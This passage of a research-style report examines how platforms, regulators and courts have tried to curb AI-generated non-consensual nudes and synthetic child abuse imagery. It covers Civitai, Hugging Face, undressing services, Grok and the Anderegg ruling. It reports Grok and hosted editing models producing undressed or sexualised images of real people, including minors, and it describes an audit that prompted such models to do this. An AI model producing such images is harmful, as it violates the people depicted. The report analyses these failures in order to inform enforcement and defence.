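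Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor and announced in May that it would stop taking credit cards on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

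After nearly two years of critical press coverage, the threat to Civitai's income led it to go from discouraging these models to banning them within about a month. But a payment company can put pressure only on a business that needs its services, and even that business may find other ways to take money. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites Civitai's use of cryptocurrency payments as an example.

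In the latest broad count, which runs to 31 May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models that their makers advertised for uses at least one major site restricts. They found 23,947, including 10,678 on Civitai, more than on any other site. They counted each version of a model, and each copy on a different site, separately.

The total is a poor measure of how well Civitai enforces its own rules, because the largest category, models for sexualised poses, is one Civitai doesn't restrict, and many other models copied fictional characters. Across all eight sites, 935 models imitated real people and 1,105 advertised minors in sexual contexts. An AI classifier assigned these categories from the models' descriptions and sample content, and the category for minors doesn't separate realistic models from those for drawings. Even so, 1,105 is a troubling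 number, because anyone could find these models with a keyword search.

### Hugging Face: complaints and regulators

Hawkins and colleagues found that Hugging Face had a stricter policy than Civitai. It prohibited sexual content involving minors and publishing content without the explicit consent of the people shown. But they found almost 200 models of real people there in December 2024, and concluded that the site may have acted mainly on complaints.

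In 2024, shortly before Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, IEEE Spectrum asked Hugging Face why it still offered the model. Hugging Face said it did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer version, leaving the choice to the user.

Civitai's ban led users to re-upload more than 5,000 of its models to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found. In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models that broke the company's policy, including models of teenage celebrities, and the company removed only some of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Kamachee and colleagues note that some of the re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

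An Australian industry standard requires hosting sites to have rules against using their services for child sexual exploitation material. According to *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), from the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sites must also respond promptly to reports, have systems to disrupt and deter misuse, and require users to reduce the risk that a model will generate this material.

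In November 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. eSafety said Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make abuse material, including depictions of real children and survivors of abuse. Everyone with an account must now take steps to prevent such misuse of the models they upload. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken the new terms, it must enforce them or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. A summary in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) describes the duty more narrowly, as applying to users who upload "powerful models".

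The change gives eSafety a rule to enforce, but the regulator's announcement does not include the number of models removed. Hugging Face has to enforce the terms only once it becomes aware of a breach, so the effect of this duty depends on how actively the company looks for breaches.

*Unmoderated by Design*, an audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the research organisation AI Forensics, suggested that Hugging Face was missing a great deal. The audit covered Spaces, which are small apps that run models in a web browser. In June the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or videos. Only 3% of these apps checked the results for prohibited content, and none checked the user's request.

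Next, the researchers prompted the models behind nine popular image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. Finally, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. An AI classifier judged 73% of them sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which comes to about 53 requests for CSAM.

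Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. Someone who kept rewording a failed request would count several times. Their experiment still shows that people try to make CSAM with ordinary editing tools on a mainstream site.

Hugging Face Spaces also weaken the defence that a hosting site can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. When Hugging Face runs the model on its own servers, it could check requests and images like the operator of any other hosted model.

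The audit drew official attention within days. On 30 July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a report in WIRED in a letter asking Hugging Face what immediate and long-term steps it would take. The same day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the audit's findings.

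### Where removed models go

These studies counted files, uploads and posts, which give only partial evidence of a takedown's effect. The best test would follow the banned models and their users, and compare downloads and abusive images before and after the takedown, but none of the studies did this.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai before the ban, and a year later Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on eight sites. The 97% difference is not a reliable measure of decline, because Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for a limited list of keywords. A keyword search can miss many models. Wang and colleagues found only 621 restricted models of any kind on Hugging Face, where 404 Media had counted more than 5,000 models of real people, although Hugging Face may have deleted many of those in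 the meantime.

The 5,000 re-uploads equal about 15% of the models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, which gives a rough idea of how much moved to one site. The rest may have gone to other sites or private collections, or become harder to find. If most users could no longer find them, the ban had some effect even though copies survived.

Wang and colleagues found that an archive's share of the new models in their sample rose sharply in April 2025, to 62%. Of the new models on the archive that month, 79% had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The researchers describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published.

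Bulk copying by the archive seems a better explanation. All its models come from other sites, and developers kept publishing restricted models on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May. The ban on real people began near the end of May, so these monthly figures are weak evidence of its effect.

Of the 8,318 models in the archive, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available. That share is far below the 63% in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, probably because the samples differ. Wang and colleagues searched the archive for restricted models in general, while *From Celebrities to Anyone* looked at models shared by forum users, who have most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone.

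Copies also reach businesses that run models for customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the restricted models on two such services, including 1,517 from the archive. Deleting a model from Civitai does not remove it from these services, but their operators can block requests or stop offering the model.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured displacement more rigorously, though for images rather than models. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing intimate images without consent, and a large deepfake site closed within a week. The researchers estimated how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted on three other sites without these events, based on activity in other kinds of pornography there. Posts and requests rose above the estimate, and the increase lasted.

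This is good evidence that activity can move when a major site closes. It doesn't show that total activity stayed the same, because the study did not compare the increase with what the closed site would have hosted. One of the three sites also began to grow before either the bill or the closure, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two. None of these studies measured how many people moved to private chats, where researchers can't count them.

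### Screening an adapter without using it

Once a harmful model has spread, deleting one copy does little, so a hosting site needs to catch it on upload. The site can't lawfully generate CSAM to test whether an adapter was made for that purpose, but it can check the adapter in other ways.

The easiest check uses metadata, which includes the file's name, tags, description and sample pictures. Wang and colleagues tested their AI classifier against human judgement on 500 models. About 88% of the uses it flagged as restricted were correctly flagged, and it found 94% of the restricted uses that the humans had found. The researchers had first searched for suspicious keywords, so most of the models really were restricted. On a site where most uploads are harmless, a larger share of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

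Metadata also helps only if the uploader provides it. Wang and colleagues traced archived files to 942 repositories (online folders) on Hugging Face, and 80% of these had no description or an empty one. A missing description doesn't prove abuse, but a site could require uploaders to write a description before it publishes their model.

A second check compares the file's hash with those of models that other sites have removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share these hashes. Civitai could have sent Hugging Face the hashes of the files it banned in May 2025, and Hugging Face could then have recognised unchanged copies when people uploaded them. This check can't detect new or altered models, but it doesn't require anyone to judge what a model draws and should produce almost no false alarms.

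Hugging Face already works with the security firm Protect AI to scan files for malicious code, according to eSafety's guide to the platform. These scans protect the computers of people who download models rather than the people whom the models depict, but automatic checks on uploads are clearly feasible.

The third approach is to look for signs in the adapter itself that its maker trained it on illegal images. Gaussian probing does this by examining signals inside the model, and Africa and colleagues' method does it by examining the weights. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, University of Bristol, 2026) proposes combining several such tests. The framework has to work without producing any images or knowing which words activate the harmful content, since the maker may have disguised them.

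Budd and colleagues propose a framework that examines how a model represents information as numbers, the path it takes from noise towards a picture, and its weights. If each test detects different signs, combining them could catch adapters that any single test would miss. The researchers present the framework as promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so its error rates are unknown. The evidence for Gaussian probing is stronger because its developers tested it on real CSAM adapters.

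When a user trains an adapter on a hosting site's own servers, the site can check the training images directly, for example against hashes of known CSAM. This could cover many adapters. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's figure of 446,000 adapters trained through the site in 2024.

No screening method will help at a site whose operators won't use it, and Wang and colleagues found no content rules at the archive. But the archive doesn't store all its files itself. Hugging Face hosted copies of about a quarter of the restricted models the archive listed, uploaded by 424 accounts. Hugging Face could disable many of the archive's download links without the archive's cooperation by checking those accounts and comparing their files with a shared list of hashes.

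## Undressing services: lawsuits, shutdowns and removal duties

Using an undressing service takes no technical skill, unlike running a model downloaded from a hosting site. The user uploads a photograph to a website, and a model on the operator's servers makes the fake nude, for as little as $1 on some services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that these services typically build on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The institute, which researches online abuse and extremism, did not try the services itself.

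A survey found 181 undressing websites in March 2026, with a combined average of 40.1 million visitors a month. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers in a single month. The market has probably grown, but these figures can't show by how much, because the later survey covered about five times as many sites. Someone who used several sites may also have been counted more than once.

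### What a public business needs

Unlike a man who runs a model at home, an undressing service needs customers, a way to take their money, a domain name and a host. A few large companies provide much of this infrastructure, although the institute does not suggest that they know what they are supporting. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served about 58% of the 181 sites, and one registrar had supplied 36% of the domain names. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that 53 of a separate sample of 85 sites let users sign in through Google.

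Any of these suppliers could disrupt many services by refusing to deal with them, but operators can quickly switch to another. Many operators also own several sites. When the institute examined 28 sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, so a count of closed websites may overstate the number of businesses that stopped. Payment companies made Civitai ban models of real people, but they have less power over undressing services, many of which accept cryptocurrency.

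### Closing websites

In the summer of 2024, a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-generated nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make them was still online. That August, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024).

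The operators were in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere, so Chiu could not easily bring them before a California court. Riana Pfefferkorn told Fortune that he might not need to, because if they failed to appear, he could win by default and seek orders requiring registrars, hosts and payment companies to stop serving them.

In June 2025 San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu announced a first settlement and said that 10 sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the case had grown to cover 22 services by February 2026. Two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more. But the number of closed sites had risen only to 11, and Chiu said they were shut "at least in California".

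People outside California can still use a site that blocks only California to make fake nude images of Californians. Chiu's office has not published a later traffic figure to compare with the 200 million visits, so the number of people who stopped using such services is unknown.

One of the companies that Chiu expected to defeat by default had also attracted attention from regulators in Britain and Australia. In November 2025 Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, fined it £50,000 for failing to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports a further £5,000 fine for not answering Ofcom's requests for information. The company blocked users with British internet addresses from its site.

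The fine was for missing age checks rather than for undressing people, so it would not have applied to a service that admitted only adults. It also seems to have had little effect on other operators. On 1 April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still reach 163 of its 181 sites from Britain, and only two of them verified users' ages. Another 61 asked users to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 had no age check.

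In Australia, eSafety found that schoolchildren had used the same company's services to make sexual images of their classmates, and formally warned the company in September 2025. In November the company withdrew three services that had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety did not name the company, but AFP identified it as the one Ofcom had fined. The services later returned to Australia under a new owner, this time with age checks.

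Meanwhile, eSafety (2026) reported that Australian traffic to another service rose sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 visits a month by March 2026. The timing suggests that some users moved there from the withdrawn services. Even if all of its visits came from those users, they would make up only about 40% of the visits the withdrawn services lost. The other users may have gone to sites that eSafety did not report on, or stopped using such services.

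In March 2026, Australian codes began requiring AI services that can generate sexual material to check users' ages. In May, eSafety ordered a growing undressing service to comply, and in June that service and two associated ones withdrew from Australia. According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*, the country's seven most widely used undressing services had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Australians had visited them hundreds of thousands of times a month.

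No other regulator has reported such a broad result, but it applies only to Australia and may be temporary. The services that left in June said they would stay offline until they had suitable age checks. These checks can stop a 14-year-old from using the services on a classmate's photograph, which is a large part of the problem in schools, but they do not stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a child. The Australian government has said it intends to ban undressing services altogether.

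### Advertisements and app stores

In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Facebook and Instagram. Other advertisers continued, and *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report by Patane, describes four networks of Facebook pages that advertised such services between August 2025 and March 2026. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, posted more than 74,000 promotions for one service in under a year.

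Removing the advertisements might not greatly reduce visits to the largest services. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the ten most visited sites got 2.7% of their traffic from display advertising and another 3.6% from links on social media. More than half of the visits were direct, such as when people typed in the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. Some direct visitors may have first found the site through an advertisement, so these shares probably understate the importance of advertising. But Indicator also found that the advertisements on Meta mostly promoted smaller services, while the most popular services relied on referrals from adult websites and on returning customers.

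App stores have had clearer results. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could digitally undress women, and the stores removed most of them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found numerous undressing apps in March, but the same searches found none in June. The stores can evidently remove apps that openly advertise this purpose, but a search for undressing apps would not find an ordinary photo editor that can do the same thing because its safeguards are weak.

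### Banning the tool

Britain has gone beyond age checks. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The generator can be a program, a file or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the generator from being used on people who had not consented.

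This offence concerns fake images of adults, while the Act deals separately with CSA image generators. The offence could still protect children, because many services will undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, and closing a service also stops schoolchildren from using it.

The words "makes or adapts" could also cover someone who privately retrains an open-weight model to produce fake nudes. But the police would have to find out what was on that person's computer, whereas an undressing service advertises to the public. When a service's owner is abroad, a warning to its hosting company may be enough to take the site down. Under the Act, a host that did not know it was storing such a tool is protected only if it removes the tool promptly once it finds out.

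It is too early to judge the results. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), the Home Office's guidance to police on the offence, appeared only in October. The 163 sites accessible from Britain in April, three months before the ban took effect, provide a useful baseline.

A ban on tools also has to distinguish an undressing service from a general image editor that someone can misuse. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) condemns both undressing apps and xAI's conduct, but argues that the law is so broad that xAI is probably right.

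### Removing an image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, deals mainly with images. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must take down an image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act. The duty covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

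Suppose a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate on a social network. She can now have it removed within two days, which may prevent most of the school from seeing it. But the boy still has his copy, and the undressing service can make a different picture from the same photograph, which would require a new removal request. The girl will probably not be able to find out which service he used. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the Los Angeles Times that the images carry no identifying marks linking them to a website.

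In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, because they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images from their platforms. A company could satisfy that demand by adding a request form and keep offering its undressing tool. The FTC said in the letters that it had not formally determined that the companies had broken the law.

In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains to victims how to report platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline. Warnings and complaints are signs of enforcement, but measuring compliance would require knowing how many valid requests platforms received and what share they met on time.

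That month, a court imposed the first sentence under the criminal part of the Act, sending a man to prison for 15 years. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes included threats of violence and real sexual images as well as AI-generated ones, so his sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for fake images alone. In June, the Justice Department had seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The seizures too removed places to view the images, but not the tools used to make them.

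### What xAI could do about Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a hosted model built into the social network X. In late 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by publicly asking Grok to undress them, and it often posted the result beneath the original. It also made sexualised images of children. After an outcry, xAI restricted access to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January.

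The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and the start of April 2026. Most came between the end of December and 11 January. Users still made about 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March, but by then Grok appeared to have stopped producing the pictures.

These numbers are counts of attempts, so they don't measure how often the safeguards failed. The surge had also passed its peak before 14 January, so the payment requirement, bad publicity or a loss of novelty must explain part of the fall. The better evidence that the restrictions worked is that people kept asking but Grok apparently stopped complying. That evidence comes from public posts on X and doesn't cover private requests.

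Despite the restrictions, sexualised pictures from December were still on X in late March. Patane found that Grok sometimes recommended and linked to services when users asked which app could undress someone. Grok refused when the institute asked it for a list of such apps, so its behaviour may have depended on where, when or how people asked.

According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the scandal prompted the British government to bring an existing offence into force in February 2026. The offence covers creating intimate images of adults without their consent. But IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymous accounts, difficulties with platform data and international borders can still hinder investigations into Grok images.

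xAI hosted Grok itself but still released the feature without adequate protection. Hosting did let the company change the feature for every user within days of the outcry, which Stability AI could not do for the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. The owners of undressing services have the same control over the models on their own servers, but they make money by not using it, so regulators have to put pressure on them or on the companies they depend on.

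## Prosecuting users: United States v. Anderegg and Operation Cumberland

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, regulators have no web host or payment company to pressure. Prosecutors can still charge him over the images he makes, but only if the police learn of them and the law forbids them. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that the Constitution protected one man's possession of obscene synthetic images of children in his own home. Most misuse of image generators remains criminal after the ruling, which matters most for people who keep their images to themselves, whom the police rarely find anyway.

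### The charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC's CyberTipline for sending what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the user had also told the minor that he made the pictures with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home and devices.

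Prosecutors allege that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that extended what it could depict, and generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such images to a child under 16. They concede that the images do not show a real child and cannot be linked to one.

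Anderegg asked the trial judge in Wisconsin to dismiss the charges. In February 2025, according to My Privacy Blog's *A collision between constitutional rights, child safety, and rapidly advancing AI technology*, the judge dismissed the possession charge but let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal. Because there had been no trial, the judges assumed for the appeal that the allegations were true.

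### Obscenity, real children and the home

Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, which rests on a series of Supreme Court decisions. The First Amendment protects most speech but not obscenity. A picture is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest (roughly, an unhealthy interest in sex), if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

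In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not punish a man merely for having three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house. The Court held that what a man reads or watches while "sitting alone in his own house" is none of the state's business. Later decisions held that this right does not cover selling obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines, even for private use.

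The Court treats images of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it allowed states to ban their distribution whether or not they are obscene, because the images record a child's abuse, their circulation adds to the harm, and sales give people a reason to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possession at home as well. It accepted Ohio's ban because the state was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, rather than protect a viewer's mind as Georgia had.

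In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexual conduct, including computer-generated images. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered images that were not obscene and did not involve the harm to real children on which *Ferber* and *Osborne* had depended. Congress responded in 2003 with 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which prohibits obscene depictions of minors, whether or not the minor exists.

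The combination of these rules looks like this:

| Image | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene, showing adults | States may prohibit distribution | Protected by *Stanley* |
| Sexual, showing a real child | Criminal, whether or not it is obscene | Criminal, as *Osborne* allows |
| Sexual but not obscene, showing an invented child | Protected by *Free Speech Coalition* | Protected by *Free Speech Coalition* |
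| Obscene, showing an invented child | Criminal under § 1466A | Criminal under § 1466A, but the Seventh Circuit held this unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg |

The Supreme Court had never decided a case about someone keeping obscene images of fictional children at home. The Seventh Circuit had to determine whether such images were more like the films in *Stanley* or the photographs in *Osborne*.

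### Why the government lost

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce, since Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Prosecutors had also conceded that they would base the possession charge only on the images Anderegg kept at home. The government then argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material showing adults, but the judges held that the decision had depended on where the material was rather than what it showed.

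The government could still override the right if it had a strong enough reason, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons, all of which the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002.

| Government's argument in *Anderegg* | Supreme Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Offenders may use synthetic images to groom children | The government can't ban material for adults just because it may reach children |
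| Viewing the images may make abuse seem normal | The connection between the images and later abuse was too remote |
| A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse | If synthetic images were an equal substitute, few people would risk abusing children to make real ones |
| Investigators increasingly can't tell synthetic images from real ones | The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

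The Supreme Court had left open the possibility of a ban if the government showed a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and child abuse. But the Seventh Circuit found that the government had merely repeated its old arguments, and the judges' own review of some of the research was inconclusive. They had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to modern image generators, but they couldn't overrule the Supreme Court.

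The fourth argument has changed most since 2002. IWF analysts can no longer reliably recognise synthetic pictures by sight, and prosecutors charging someone under the ordinary CSAM law may have to prove that a picture shows a real child. They can avoid this problem by charging under Section 1466A, which requires them to prove only that the picture is obscene and depicts a minor.

The ruling makes that route unreliable for images that a person in Wisconsin, Illinois or Indiana keeps at home. Police there can usually match a known abuse photograph to a hotline's records, but if they find a realistic picture of a child nobody recognises, they may have to prove that she exists or find another charge. The government fears that people who possess photographs of real abuse will escape conviction as a result. The risk is real, but many collections contain both kinds of image, and a prosecutor needs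 to prove the case on only some of the images.

### What remains a crime

The appeal concerned only possession, so the ruling left in place the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images. Anderegg could still go to prison for sending them to a minor. The decision also doesn't protect people who sell synthetic images or post them on a forum.

The production charge matters most to private users of open-weight models because they made the images they keep, while someone who collects films at home, as in *Stanley*, may have made none of them. The right to keep an image gives a user little protection if the government can punish him for making it.

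The judges did not decide whether the government can punish someone who generates obscene images at home and never shows them to anyone. A defendant could argue that *Stanley* would mean nothing for AI images if it did not cover making them. Prosecutors could reply that the Supreme Court has refused for decades to extend *Stanley* beyond possession. The second argument has more precedent behind it, but those cases involved selling, importing and transporting obscene material, not generating a picture that stays on a laptop.

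Images of identifiable children also remain criminal. In 2002 the Supreme Court distinguished wholly virtual images from "morphed" ones, which are made by altering innocent photographs of real children. It did not rule on the ban on morphed images because nobody in the case had challenged it, but noted that such images affect real children and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. The ruling in *Anderegg* would not have helped the Kansas man described in Little Apple Post's *Prison* (2025), who received 25 years after he uploaded photographs of women and children he knew to a public AI platform and merged them into hundreds of abuse images. He had also uploaded existing CSAM.

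### Two judges ask for guidance

Judge Lee wrote the court's opinion and a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. Judge Kolar joined the separate opinion, so two of the three judges who ruled for Anderegg wanted the law reconsidered.

Lee pointed out that some justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice Thomas had written that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling reason to regulate a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, technology may have reached that point. To use this argument, the government would need to show that synthetic images prevent convictions, and the record in *Anderegg* did not contain enough evidence to decide the issue.

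Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found CSAM in a major dataset used to train image models, so demand for AI-generated images might increase demand for real abuse images to use as training data. This would revive the concern in *Osborne* about markets.

This argument is weak for a base model trained on LAION-5B, because the dataset's compilers were not paying anyone to make more CSAM. It is much stronger for an adapter that an offender has deliberately trained on photographs of a particular victim. Even then, the government would have to show that such training leads people to seek or produce new photographs, not just reuse old ones.

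In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also argued that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. A case about a drawing had already reached the Court in March, when *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked it to review Eddie Seaton's conviction under § 1466A. Seaton, whom Hall and Carpenter represent, had argued that the law could not apply to images of fictional children. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

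Seaton's case is poorly suited to resolving the questions Lee raised. The jury convicted him of receiving obscene images, and *Stanley* does not protect receipt. His lawyers also describe the image as a hand-drawn cartoon that looks like no real person, so nobody would mistake it for a photograph of abuse.

In an earlier case, *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit had upheld the possession clause against a challenge to the clause as a whole. Anderegg challenged only its use against him, so the two rulings can both stand, although they make the law harder to predict for someone who keeps such images at home.

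### A conviction in Ohio and a law in Texas

Six months before the ruling in *Anderegg*, a federal jury in Ohio convicted Cody Prater of receiving and possessing both CSAM and obscene AI-generated images. The US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* says that he had used a text-to-image program and had videos of real babies and toddlers. He too had invoked the First Amendment before trial, but the judge ruled that it does not protect receiving or possessing obscene AI images of child abuse.

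The Ohio judge and the Seventh Circuit disagree about possession, but the Seventh Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Ohio, which is in a different circuit. An official at Homeland Security Investigations, which investigated Prater, said that his conviction showed "no distinction under the law" between images of real victims and AI-generated ones. That overstated the law even before August, since prosecutors have to prove obscenity for synthetic images but not for images of real children.

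The disagreement would have mattered less to Prater than it does to Anderegg, because the videos of real children would have been criminal under either court's view. Prater faced 15 to 40 years in prison on some of the charges.

Texas has passed a broader law. Since 1 September 2025, Senate Bill 20 has made it a felony to possess, view or promote obscene material that appears to show a child under 18, whether the child is real, a cartoon or AI-generated. A first offence carries up to two years in a state jail and a fine of up to $10,000. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

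WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) notes that *Anderegg* may lead to a constitutional test of the Texas law. Texas courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but a defendant who only kept synthetic images at home could make the same argument from *Stanley*.

The law also worries people who have nothing to do with AI. Critics fear that it could reach anime and manga with young-looking characters. A comic shop in Weslaco took early issues of *Dragon Ball* off its shelves because they show the hero naked as a child. A comic with serious artistic value is not obscene, so a prosecution over it would probably fail, but a shopkeeper may give up a few sales to avoid the risk.

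### Operation Cumberland

Operation Cumberland, which took place while the Anderegg case was before the American courts, targeted the users of a Danish platform. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the results in February 2025 and called it one of the first operations against wholly AI-generated CSAM. The main suspect was a Danish man who ran the online platform to distribute images he had made, and Danish police traced his customers. Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material* quotes Europol as saying that users made a symbolic payment and received a password.

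Danish police identified subscribers and notified the authorities in their countries. Most of the arrests took place on 26 February. According to Europol figures in Albanian Daily News' *25 Arrested in Global Hit Against AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), 19 countries took part, and police identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 of them and searched 33 houses. They also seized 173 electronic devices, according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*.

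Police had arrested about 9% of the suspects when Europol published these figures, though it expected more arrests. Europol said that the lack of national legislation on such material had made the investigation "exceptionally challenging", since a subscriber's conduct might be a crime in one country but not in another.

An arrest is also only the start of a case. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Operation Cumberland* that police in Australia searched the homes of two alleged subscribers, found suspected child abuse material on their devices and charged both with possessing it. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes an arrest in Banja Luka, after which police prepared a report for the local prosecutor. Neither account gives a verdict.

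The seller was very probably the man convicted in Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), which contains the judgments of a Danish district court and an appeal court. OpenVoiceNews' *Authorities Sound Alarm Over Surge in AI-Driven Abuse Content* (2025) links the conviction to Operation Cumberland. However, the judgments do not mention the operation, and they concern images the man had in November 2023, while Europol said the main suspect was arrested in November 2024.

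The man possessed 36,209 realistic images he had made with programs on his own computer. From March to November 2023 he distributed images through a website, a chat channel and paid subscriptions, earning at least €3,329. He admitted the facts but argued that the law did not cover pictures of children who did not exist.

Danish law has covered realistic images of invented children since 2003. The test is whether a picture looks like a photograph, or nearly so, regardless of whether the child exists. Police had therefore excluded obvious fakes, such as pictures of people with three or four arms, from their count. This test avoids the problem of proof that troubled the American judges, and it covers more synthetic pictures as image models improve.

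In January 2025 the district court sentenced him to 15 months in prison but suspended 12 of them, partly because nobody had shown that his models were trained on real abuse images. In June the appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months. Five of its six members voted to make him serve all of it, citing the scale of the distribution and the fact that he did some of it for money.

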